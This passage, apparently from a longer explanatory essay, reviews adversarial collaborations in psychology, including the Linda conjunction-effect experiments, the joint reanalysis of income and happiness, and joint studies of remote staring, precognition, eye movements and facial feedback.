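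This explained the data, but Latham and Erez could still disagree about what it meant for workplaces. Consulting staff would add little to their effort, as Latham's results suggested, if most managers explain the goals they set, but it could bring a real gain, as Erez's results suggested, if most managers simply give orders. Experiments on instructions can't show which of these managers usually do.

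### The Linda problem

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known puzzle describes Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and was deeply concerned about social justice as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by "representativeness", meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits their picture of a typical case, and Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

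Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that such errors shrink or even vanish if the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. People who see both descriptions side by side do mostly get the frequency question right. But in 1996 Kahneman and Tversky showed the descriptions to separate groups, and the average estimate was again higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Since each person in such a study judges only one description, the group averages break the rule but no individual contradicts herself.

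Hertwig suspected that participants gave high numbers because the word "and" is ambiguous. As Mellers and colleagues explain, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everybody who is either. A participant who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a high number. Hertwig tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who judged the "and" version, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning they should use.

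Kahneman conceded that "and" could be ambiguous but did not believe that his own participants had misread it. He also thought "who are" was practically an instruction to think of a smaller group within a larger one, so he agreed with Hertwig that this wording would remove the effect. Hertwig then proposed a compromise, "bank tellers and are feminists", which he predicted would also remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not.

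### Three experiments with and without filler items

Mellers ran the joint experiments with American students, who estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. They did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. The likely category for James was artists, and the unlikely one was Republicans. Each student judged only one of the disputed descriptions per story.

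In the first experiment, the students also judged one filler item for each story, an extra category such as high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without fillers, and Kahneman proposed one with five fillers, in which the students first ranked all six categories from most to least frequent. The table gives the average estimates. There is a conjunction effect if the estimate for a combined description is significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers or Republicans alone.

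| Description | One filler item | No filler items | Five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linda** | | | |
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| **James** | | | |
| Artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
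| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Republicans who are artists | 26.5 | 24.0 | not tested |

With one filler item, "and are" produced a conjunction effect for Linda, as Kahneman had predicted. "Who are" also produced one, which neither rival had expected, but no wording produced one for James. Without fillers, "and" still produced the effect for Linda and now produced it for James, but "and are" produced it for neither. Hertwig had predicted this result, and Kahneman wrote that it was a complete surprise to him. With five fillers, "and are" produced the effect again for Linda and for the first time for James.

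The evidence that the effect disappeared is stronger than the evidence that it returned. For Linda, the gap between "and are" and "bank tellers" fell from 15.6 points to 0.4 without fillers, a drop far too large to be chance. It then rose to 8.5 points with five fillers, but each group had only about 40 students. The standard error of that rise (the typical size of chance variation) is about 5 points, so a rise of 8 could be chance. The experiments also differed in other ways. Students at Ohio State University did the first as homework for course credit and the second for a dollar, while the third took place in a classroom at Berkeley and added the ranking task.

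### How each rival read the results

Both rivals accepted that filler items lead people to compare categories, and that comparing them makes the effect more likely. In the first experiment, about two thirds of the students, without being told to, gave numbers for the description and the filler that added up to exactly 100. They had evidently divided the 100 people between the two categories. Only a third of the Munich students had done the equivalent, which may be why "who are" produced an effect in Ohio but not in Munich.

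Hertwig argued that ambiguity explained the experiment without fillers, where only the ambiguous wording produced an effect. He admitted that ambiguity seemed to matter less in the other two experiments. He also objected to drawing conclusions from comparisons between groups. When Mellers added the five fillers, the effect returned because estimates for "bank tellers" dropped from 21.4 to 14.3, while those for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly moved. Hertwig concluded that an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

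Kahneman thought that the experiments with fillers had conclusively refuted the ambiguity explanation, since "and" and "and are" gave the same results in both. To explain the exception, he proposed that people comparing several categories form a quick picture of a typical feminist bank teller, whereas people who see a single phrase study it and notice that "and are" narrows the group. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the data, but he said it could be tested, because if he was right, a mild mental distraction should bring the effect back even without fillers. He also suggested asking participants to mark on a diagram which group of women they had in mind, which would have tested Hertwig's original claim directly.

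In the joint conclusion, Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that representativeness can be overridden under some conditions.

### The 2021 replication

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 online participants in four groups. They preregistered the study and used no filler items, so it most closely resembles the experiment Hertwig had proposed.

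For Linda, the average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and", and 19.6 with "and are". The conjunction effect therefore appeared with "and are" even without fillers, the condition in which it had vanished in 2001. The two wordings gave almost the same estimate, and the data fitted the assumption that they are equivalent more than ten times as well as Hertwig's claim that "and" inflates the numbers. For James, there was no conjunction effect. Participants expected 18.4 Republicans, 15.2 "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 with "and are".

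Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James's description is less typical of an artist than Linda's is of a feminist. Participants expected 58 of 100 people like Linda to be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James to be artists. Earlier studies had found that the effect is more likely when one part of the description seems very probable and the other very improbable. This explanation would fit Kahneman's theory, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the James result, and they call the James findings inconclusive on the ambiguity question.

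The Linda result supports the prediction Kahneman made before the joint study and counts against the explanation he gave after it. If people who see a single phrase study it and notice what "and are" implies, the effect should not have returned. A defender of his explanation could reply that online participants read less carefully than students do, but that new hypothesis would need its own test.

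Hertwig's ambiguity explanation did badly, but his doubts about comparing groups look stronger. The "and are" estimates for Linda were close to 20 in two joint experiments, one without fillers and one with five, and in the replication (21.8, 22.8 and 19.6). The estimates for bank tellers were 21.4, 14.3 and 9.9. Whether an effect appeared depended mostly on how rare the participants thought bank tellers were.

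Participants in the replication also estimated percentages for the American population. They thought that 8.6% of people were bank tellers and that 11.0% were bank tellers and feminists. Resemblance to Linda can't explain this small conjunction effect, because these questions weren't about her. The participants who judged bank tellers also estimated that 21% of women and 10% of men were bank tellers, but both figures can't be higher than the 8.6% they gave for everyone. Some of the conjunction effect may come from people's trouble with percentages.

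### Regret

Kahneman had claimed that people are more likely to regret something they did than something they failed to do. For example, an investor who sells shares just before they rise sharply feels worse than one who never bought them, even though both missed the same profit. Gilovich and Medvec then found that old people spend much more time regretting what they had not done than what they had done. Kahneman replied that these regrets are wistful and almost pleasant, so they hardly trouble anyone.

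In *Varieties of regret*, Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman (1998) studied the emotions that people associate with each kind of regret. They report that regrets about actions mainly involve "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets about inaction come in two forms, one wistful and nostalgic, as Kahneman had argued, and the other close to despair, as Gilovich and Medvec had maintained. This result narrowed the dispute from whether regrets about inaction hurt to which ones do.

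### Money spent and money lost

The dispute with the British economists was about loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining the same sum. They disagreed about whether someone buying a mug feels the price as a loss or only as a gain passed up. Suppose losses weigh twice as much as gains, and a person would be equally happy with a free mug or a gift of £6. That person will pay only £3 for the mug if paying feels like a loss, but the full £6 if it feels like passing up a gain.

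According to *Is there loss aversion in buying?*, a 2003 working paper by Kahneman and the economists, two earlier experiments had both found that people's preferences depend on what they already have, contrary to the standard theory of consumer choice. Kahneman had run one with Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in 1990, and the British group had published the other in 1997. The results differed on whether buyers treat the price as a loss, which the British group expected and Kahneman did not.

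The joint experiment did not settle the question, but its results fitted the view that buyers do feel the price as a loss. The published paper, *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005), connects the question to the difficulty of using surveys to put a price on goods that nobody sells, such as clean air. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the survey result depends heavily on which of the two amounts economists ask about. If buyers also feel the price as a loss, they would offer less, which would help explain the gap.

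### Expert intuition

Kahneman and Gary Klein collaborated by discussing existing evidence, without running a new experiment. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, traces their disagreement partly to early experience. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go, and used it if they saw no problem.

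The two agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, and that it deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care can learn to spot an infection in a newborn before blood tests show it. Nobody can learn to pick winning shares in the same way, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Misleading feedback is worse than none. An early twentieth-century physician became known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

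Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. They recommended looking instead at the conditions in which the person learned. Someone may be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. A financial analyst, for instance, may be good at predicting how a company's products will sell but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

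Kahneman and Klein continued to disagree about how often confident intuitions are wrong, and about replacing experts with formulas. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, had found that statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in only 8. Both men accepted that formulas do better when the cues are weak, mainly because a formula applies them consistently. When organisations struggled to introduce formulas, Kahneman usually saw the difficulty as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formulas.

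Kahneman and Klein gave different accounts of how much they agreed. In "A Failure to Disagree", they wrote that, to their surprise, they agreed most of the time. After Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein wrote in *Conversations With Kahneman* that the title phrase had been Kahneman's idea and was somewhat misleading, "because we disagreed all the time". Both accounts could be true if the two mostly agreed about when intuition works but not about how often those conditions are met. They acknowledged that their conditions were not new, and neither had made a prediction that could fail. The project shows that rivals can define the limits of their claims through discussion, but it did not test whether those limits were correct.

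### Are messy results a good sign?

Latham, Erez and Locke explained why their results conflicted. The projects on regret and expert intuition narrowed each dispute to more precise questions. The projects on loss aversion and the Linda problem left their questions open, although the loss-aversion results somewhat favoured the British economists' position and the later replication supported Kahneman's original prediction about Linda.

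This record only partly supports Kahneman's view that a joint experiment will very probably produce a messy result in which both sides are wrong. The Linda study fits that view well. According to the published regret study, each side had described a real kind of regret, which sounds less messy than Kahneman's later summary that "everyone was wrong". The goal-setting study, in which he had no part, found one main cause of the conflicting results without invalidating either researcher's data. It may have succeeded because the three collaborators worked through the procedural differences systematically, whereas the Linda experiments changed the fillers, the students and the setting all at once.

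The Linda study partly supports Kahneman's explanation that each rival pushes for the experiment that will embarrass the other. Hertwig proposed the experiment without fillers, in which Kahneman's prediction failed, and Kahneman proposed the one with five fillers, in which Hertwig's failed. But Kahneman's explanation doesn't account for the effect of "who are" in the first experiment. Both men had agreed that the phrase would have no effect, so neither was trying to embarrass the other.

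Messy results, which Kahneman thought desirable, are useful only if the surprises in them are real. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman wrote that their most striking finding was that "and are" produced different results from "and" only when there were no fillers. Both rivals revised their views to account for it, but twenty years later a study with more than twice as many people in each group did not find it. Rivals would do better to repeat the experiment before revising a theory to fit a surprise. Here, one large study that randomly assigned students to see fillers or not could have shown whether the finding was real.

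## Did a joint reanalysis settle whether more money makes people happier?

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with household income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that happiness kept rising well beyond that point. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and published their explanation under the subtitle "A conflict resolved".

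### Two ways to measure happiness

Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009 to a telephone survey by the polling company Gallup. People answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt certain emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into one score, and those about sadness and worry into another. On both scores, people in households earning $90,000 to $120,000 did better than those in households earning $60,000 to $90,000, but people in households earning over $120,000 did no better than the band just below. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that the scores must start to level off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and $75,000 is the midpoint of that band. People's ratings of their lives as a whole, on a ladder from 0 to 10, kept rising even in the top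 band, so the dispute is only about feelings.

Killingsworth used a smartphone app that contacted people at random moments and asked, "How do you feel right now?", which they answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults and averaged each person's answers. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, whether from $30,000 to $60,000 or from $150,000 to $300,000. The slope was 0.109 standard deviations per unit of log income up to $80,000, and 0.110 above that. The app avoided memory errors, but its users were volunteers, whereas Gallup had dialled telephone numbers at random.

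Killingsworth suspected a ceiling effect in the Gallup data, meaning that so many people got the top score that differences between them were hidden. Someone who said yes to all three of Gallup's positive questions got the maximum whether the day had been pleasant or wonderful. He pointed out that over 70% of responses about positive feelings were at the maximum even in the lowest income group, and well over 80% in the upper groups. On his own scale, only 5.5% of responses were. If richer people with the top score were happier than poorer people with the same score, the Gallup questions could not have shown it.

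### A hypothesis both sides liked

Kahneman asked Killingsworth to collaborate, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda study, took the same role. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers say they began by accepting both results. They agreed that the app was the better measure, so average happiness does keep rising with income. They also agreed that the Gallup plateau was real and should appear in any adequate study.

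Both findings could be true if the plateau applied only to some people. The Gallup questions mainly separated unhappy people from everyone else, so the three proposed that an unhappy minority gains from income only up to a threshold, while the happier majority keeps gaining. Killingsworth's first paper partly supported this, since higher income had gone mainly with fewer negative feelings below $80,000 and mainly with more positive ones above it. But average sadness in his data kept falling above $80,000, whereas Gallup's combined measure of sadness and worry had stopped improving.

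To test the idea, they first had to decide where the plateau should start. They took $90,000, the top of the range in which Kahneman and Deaton had placed the threshold, and adjusted it for inflation to $97,000. They then split Killingsworth's data at $100,000, the nearest boundary between income bands.

They then used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen rank of happiness at each income rather than to the average, as ordinary regression does. If 100 people with the same income lined up from least to most happy, the 15th person would mark the 15th percentile. The line for that percentile shows how happiness at that rank changes as income rises. The method picks the line that minimizes people's total weighted distance from it, with a weight of 0.85 for people below the line and 0.15 for people above, so that about 15% of people fall below it. Comparing the lines for different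 percentiles shows whether happiness rises at the same rate at the bottom, middle and top of the range.

The table gives the slopes for the less happy part of the range, in points on a 100-point scale per unit of log income.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
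| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Multiplying a slope by 0.69 gives the change when income doubles. At the 15th percentile, a doubling goes with a gain of 1.3 points below $100,000 but only 0.2 above it. This change in slope was highly significant (P = 0.0002), and at the 20th percentile or below, the slopes above $100,000 did not differ significantly from zero. But the 95% interval for the upper slope at the 15th percentile is about −0.3 to 1.0, so the data are also consistent with a continued gain about half as large as the one below $100,000. At the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, the slope did not change significantly at $100,000. At the 85th, it became steeper, which the three had not expected.

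Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that each original study contained an ordinary mistake. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness but described it as happiness. The joint paper compares their questions to a dementia test that nearly all elderly patients pass. The number of errors shows how severe a patient's dementia is, but a perfect score is little help in judging how sharp a healthy person is. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hide any difference in how much happy and unhappy people gain from income.

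All these effects are small. The correlation between income and average happiness is 0.09, and the median person in a household earning $250,000 scores only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person in one earning $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache.

Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions. The agreement therefore covers only one of the two people who had claimed the plateau. In *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, the economists Capra and Kniesner (2025) later had a language model imitate Deaton in a conversation about the result, but this is not evidence of what he thinks.

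### What happens if the threshold moves

The joint analysis assumed the $100,000 threshold rather than estimating it. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, also noticed that the model fits one line below $100,000 and another above, and the two need not meet. At the 15th percentile, fitted happiness jumps upward at $100,000. The joint explanation does not predict that unhappy people suddenly feel better when their household income passes that figure, and the joint paper does not mention the jump. A jump followed by a flat stretch can also produce the same overall rise as a steady climb. When Arslan fitted a single straight line to the 15th percentile, it matched the data well up to $200,000.

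Arslan also fitted flexible curves that could bend at any income, and checked how well each model predicted observations left out of the fit. The curves did slightly better at the lower percentiles, but by less than the uncertainty in the comparison. When he required the two lines to meet at $100,000, the change of slope was no longer significant at any of the percentiles the joint paper discusses, so the striking P value depended on allowing a jump there. Arslan had only each person's average, because Killingsworth had not released the individual reports. He accepts that more data could still reveal a plateau, but argues that the evidence for one is weak.

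In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) kept the two separate lines but tried different incomes as the dividing point, choosing the one that left the smallest squared errors around the lines for average happiness. This threshold fell between $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, happiness was flat on average and at all five percentiles he examined, from the 15th to the 85th. On this analysis, the plateau exists for happy and unhappy people alike, but at about twice the income that the joint paper assumed.

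That result is fragile too. Only about 9% of the participants, some 3,000 people in three income bands, reported incomes above $200,000. By a rough calculation, if happiness kept rising at the same rate above that level, a group of this size would still fail to show a significant rise about half the time. Bennedsen cautions that the relationship may not consist of two straight lines and says more research is needed. Killingsworth was more confident about the top of the range, saying in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023) that the joint study had "pretty good data up to around $500,000 a year".

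Arslan and Bennedsen used different methods, but both find that happiness rises with income up to about $200,000, and both have too little data to say much about higher incomes. Neither supports a general plateau at $75,000, so Kahneman's concession about average happiness still looks right. The plateau among unhappy people, which preserved part of his original finding, is doubtful.

### Who are the least happy fifth?

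In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object to how the slopes are interpreted, even if the slopes are correct. A percentile is a position in a ranking, and different people may occupy it at different incomes. Suppose that the least happy people are mostly in debt at $50,000 and mostly in mourning at $150,000. The line for the 15th percentile then connects two different groups and doesn't track anyone whose income rose. Concluding that money stops helping unhappy people requires assuming that people would roughly keep their place in the ranking if their incomes changed. Rohrer and Wenz find this implausible because money solves only some people's problems.

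They also point out that the joint analysis did not control for anything else that might affect both income and happiness, such as health. Killingsworth and colleagues wrote that they were only describing associations, but they opened by asking whether larger incomes make people happier, and suggested that a high income doesn't relieve the miseries that remain above $100,000, such as heartbreak or depression. Killingsworth had been more careful in his first paper, where he found that most of the association between income and average happiness remained after controlling for age, gender, marriage and education. But such controls can't show what would happen to an unhappy person who got a raise. Arslan contrasts the study with research on lottery winners, which can better isolate the effect of money because chance decides who wins.

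*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the joint paper, printed both critical letters in October 2024, some months after Kahneman died. Killingsworth and Mellers do not appear to have published a reply.

### Later evidence and its use

Killingsworth later found that millionaires and billionaires are significantly happier than people earning over $500,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). But he compared their satisfaction with life as a whole, and according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, nobody asked the wealthy groups about their feelings from moment to moment. His study extends the 2010 finding about life ratings to much greater wealth, but it can't show whether daily happiness levels off.

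*The increasing cost of happiness*, published in 2021, bears more directly on the threshold. It used surveys from 2001 to 2019 to estimate, for each year, the income above which daily feelings still improved with income, but more slowly. That income rose faster than inflation over the period. If the same happened in the United States, adjusting the 2010 threshold for inflation would have put it too low.

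These doubts had little effect on how others used the joint paper. In March 2025, five months after the two letters appeared, Freedman (2025), in *Money does buy happiness*, still presented it to *Fortune*'s readers as a test of whether money can buy happiness. A photo caption said the collaborators had joined forces "to finally answer the question". Capra and Kniesner argue that the result undermines the case for giving extra weight to poorer people's gains when governments compare the costs and benefits of a regulation, because it doesn't show income becoming less valuable as people get richer. This seems mistaken, because if each doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness, each extra dollar matters less to a richer household, as Killingsworth pointed out in 2021.

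### Why the rivals missed the problem

In the Linda study, Kahneman and Hertwig had made opposite predictions, so almost any result would embarrass one of them. In the happiness reanalysis, Kahneman and Killingsworth backed the same hypothesis before they tested it, and if it was right, each of their earlier papers was partly right too. Neither had much reason to ask whether a single straight line would fit the unhappy group just as well. Killingsworth did the data analysis himself, although the rules Mellers had helped write in 2001 would have given the arbiter control of the data. The critics found the weaknesses by applying standard methods to data the collaborators had made public.

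The project also used no new data. Killingsworth had already analysed these reports, and the paper mentions no preregistration. The collaborators could have looked for the pattern in a random half of the 33,391 participants and tested it on the other half. They could also have converted Killingsworth's continuous scores into yes-or-no answers to see whether a plateau appeared at the same income as in the Gallup data. Asking the same people both kinds of question in a new survey would have tested the explanation even more directly.

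## What happens when one side doubts that the effect exists?

A sceptic who doubts that an effect exists has no rival explanation to test and expects only that the effect will not appear. Kahneman and Hertwig, by contrast, agreed that people make mistakes on the Linda problem but explained them differently, so an experiment could favour one explanation over the other.

When one side doubts that an effect exists, both sides can easily dismiss unwelcome results. A believer can blame a null result on the experimenter or the setting, and a sceptic can blame a positive one on error or fraud. These doubts limit how much a single study can change anyone's mind. Suppose a sceptic gives an effect one chance in a million and thinks that one study in a hundred has a hidden flaw that would produce a positive result. A positive result, however clean it looks, is then at most a hundred times as likely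 if the effect is real as if it isn't, so it can raise the sceptic's estimate only to about one in ten thousand. Suppose a believer gives the effect a 90% probability but thinks that the wrong experimenter would suppress it half the time. A null result can then lower the believer's estimate only to about 82%. Rivals can make a study more persuasive to both sides by agreeing beforehand on who runs it and how they will rule out errors.

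### The feeling of being stared at

Most people say they have felt a stare, turned round and found someone looking at them. Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic abilities ("psi"), have tested whether people can detect a gaze without their ordinary senses. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psi, had found evidence that they can. Richard Wiseman, a psychologist and a sceptic, had looked for the same effect and found nothing. In *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (1997), Wiseman and Schlitz report a joint study meant to show why their results differed.

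They worked in Wiseman's laboratory with the same equipment and procedure, and each tested 16 people, nearly all of them psychology students. Electrodes on two of the participant's fingers recorded changes in the skin's electrical activity, a sign of arousal. The experimenter was about 20 metres away and had a television picture of the participant. In each of 32 periods of 30 seconds, the experimenter either stared at the screen or looked away, following a random order that was chosen only after the experimenter had left the participant's room.

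Wiseman's participants reacted no differently when he stared (p = 0.64), but those tested by Schlitz were more aroused when she did (p = 0.04). The difference between the two groups was not significant when compared directly (p = 0.17), so the study gave little reason to choose among the explanations Wiseman and Schlitz considered. A flaw in the procedure should have affected both sets of results, and cheating would have been difficult, though not impossible. Schlitz might have been better at bringing out her participants' psychic ability, or both experimenters might have used their own to get the results they wanted.

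A second joint study produced the same pattern, which made luck a less plausible explanation. The psychologist Caroline Watt then interviewed both experimenters, and *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005) describes how differently they followed the same protocol. Schlitz prayed or collected herself before a session, joked with participants and told them that earlier experiments had worked. She found out what frightened them, such as snakes, so that she could use it while staring. Wiseman did nothing to prepare, kept the conversation businesslike and found the staring extremely boring. Schlitz thought nobody could form a real intention to influence someone without believing it might work. She wondered whether Wiseman could suspend his disbelief for a session, as an actor does.

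Experimenters' expectations do affect results in ordinary psychology. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* cites a review of 464 studies that found a substantial average effect. A warm welcome might make participants more alert, but it couldn't help them know during which half-minutes Schlitz was staring. Her manner can therefore explain her results only if people really do detect stares, or if some information leaked. Center for Inquiry (2000), an organisation of sceptics, similarly argued that such an experimenter effect would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect itself.

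Sheldrake (2001), a defender of the staring effect, suggested that sceptics who expect their stares to fail may concentrate less. If so, even a careful experiment cannot refute the effect when a sceptic does the staring. But a believer who has found the effect before should be able to find it again. Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006) did not find the earlier pattern again in their third joint study, *Of two minds*. They suggested that either something in the new study had disrupted a real psychic effect, or the first two results had come from chance or undetected flaws. The second explanation is more plausible because it needs no unknown disturbance.

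### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time. Sceptics attributed the results to flexible analysis and unpublished failures. Proponents replied with *Feeling the future*, a combined analysis of 90 experiments, which they offered as evidence that other investigators could replicate Bem's findings.

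Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated Bem's first experiment. A panel of 15 proponents, including Bem, and 14 opponents reviewed the plan twice and agreed that it was sound, a process that took about nine months. The software ran on a central server and sent the guesses straight to a public repository, so anyone could follow the results and nobody could change them unnoticed. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before they could test anyone, and outside auditors checked the software, the data and the conduct of the study.

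The researchers would declare a winner only if four statistical tests agreed. To support chance, one test had to put the true success rate below 51%, and three Bayesian tests had to show that the data were more than 25 times as probable under chance as under precognition. Support for precognition required a success rate reliably above 50% and the same ratio in favor of precognition. If the tests disagreed, the laboratories would continue to a maximum of 136,080 trials. The panel also approved in advance the conclusion the article would print for each possible outcome.

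Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of the trials with erotic pictures. At the first planned check, all four statistical tests supported the hypothesis that people guess no better than chance.

Some parapsychologists hold that believers score above chance and sceptics below it, so their scores cancel out. If so, people who did well on odd-numbered trials should also have done well on even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.03. Participants also did no better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal. Most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, but one with a fairly strong belief in the paranormal ran a site that tested 291 people. This makes it harder to attribute the result to hostile experimenters, although their beliefs could still have had a small influence that the study didn't detect.

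Kekecs and colleagues conclude that Bem's original result was probably an artefact, and that his experiment is unlikely to reveal precognition even if it exists. They do not claim to have disproved precognition. Their design would usually miss a true success rate of 50.2% or less.

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies that used these procedures, with 26,483 participants. The table gives the success rates with erotic pictures. The last column shows how much the rate typically varies by chance for that number of trials.

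| Study | Trials | Correct guesses | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem's first experiment | 1,560 | 53.07% | 1.27 points |
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% | 0.26 points |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.26 points |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.14 points |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.11 points |

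In study 1 people guessed slightly worse than chance, which nobody had predicted. Walleczek and colleagues predicted the same result for study 2 and found it (p = 0.013). If they had stopped there, proponents could have cited a strange result that a large, carefully controlled study had confirmed. But the researchers did not find it again in study 3, and they now consider a false positive the more likely explanation, since even very strict safeguards can't rule those out.

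### Eye movements and memory

Some psychologists found that people remember more words after moving their eyes from side to side, and they had already begun to debate the cause. One theory was that horizontal movements activate both halves of the brain, and another was that controlling the eyes sharpens attention. Other psychologists could not find the benefit.

In *The effect of horizontal eye movements on free recall*, Matzke and colleagues (2015) brought together proponents and sceptics of the claim that horizontal eye movements improve recall, with a neutral referee. Before they tested anyone, the two sides agreed on the best design and wrote down what they expected. They also published an agreement that fixed the analysis, and promised to submit the results to a journal whatever they showed. They judged the results by Bayes factors, a form of likelihood ratio, so the data could count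 as evidence of no effect. The tests favoured the sceptics, since the eye movements did not improve recall.

In their closing comments, the sceptics suggested that questionable research practices might partly explain the positive findings in the older research. The proponents answered with a p-curve analysis, which examines the distribution of significant p values in a set of studies. A real effect produces many very small values, while selective reporting of flukes does not. The proponents argued that selective reporting alone did not produce the earlier findings. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the effect was missing from a study they had helped to design.

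Later experiments have not settled whether the effect exists or what causes it. *Re-evaluating whether bilateral eye movements influence memory retrieval* (2020) found better memory after horizontal eye movements than after vertical ones or none. This fits the theory about the two halves of the brain, but the Bayesian evidence for a benefit over no movement was weak. *On the Effect of Bilateral Eye Movements on Memory Retrieval* (2022) found no benefit in younger or older adults. Researchers can't usefully test explanations for the effect until they can produce it reliably.

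### Does a posed smile improve mood?

The facial feedback hypothesis holds that people's facial expressions influence what they feel. In a famous 1988 experiment, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, than when they held it between their lips, which prevents one. Strack, who ran the experiment with two colleagues, writes in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science* (2017) that the hypothesis was already well established and that they wanted to know how it worked. The pen was meant to keep people from noticing that they were smiling and inferring that they were amused.

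Seventeen laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,894 participants. *Kinds of Replication* reports that the ratings differed by an average of only 0.03 points. Strack objected, among other things, that the laboratories had filmed the participants, which might have disturbed the effect. The dispute, which had been about the mechanism, was now about whether the effect existed.

For *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (2022), researchers with opposing views in the Many Smiles Collaboration first worked out which conditions should produce the effect most reliably, rather than simply repeating the disputed experiment. They then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries with three methods. Some participants copied a smile from a photograph, others moved particular facial muscles as instructed, and others held a pen in their mouths. The first two methods increased happiness,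 whether or not people were already looking at something pleasant. The evidence for the pen method was inconclusive.

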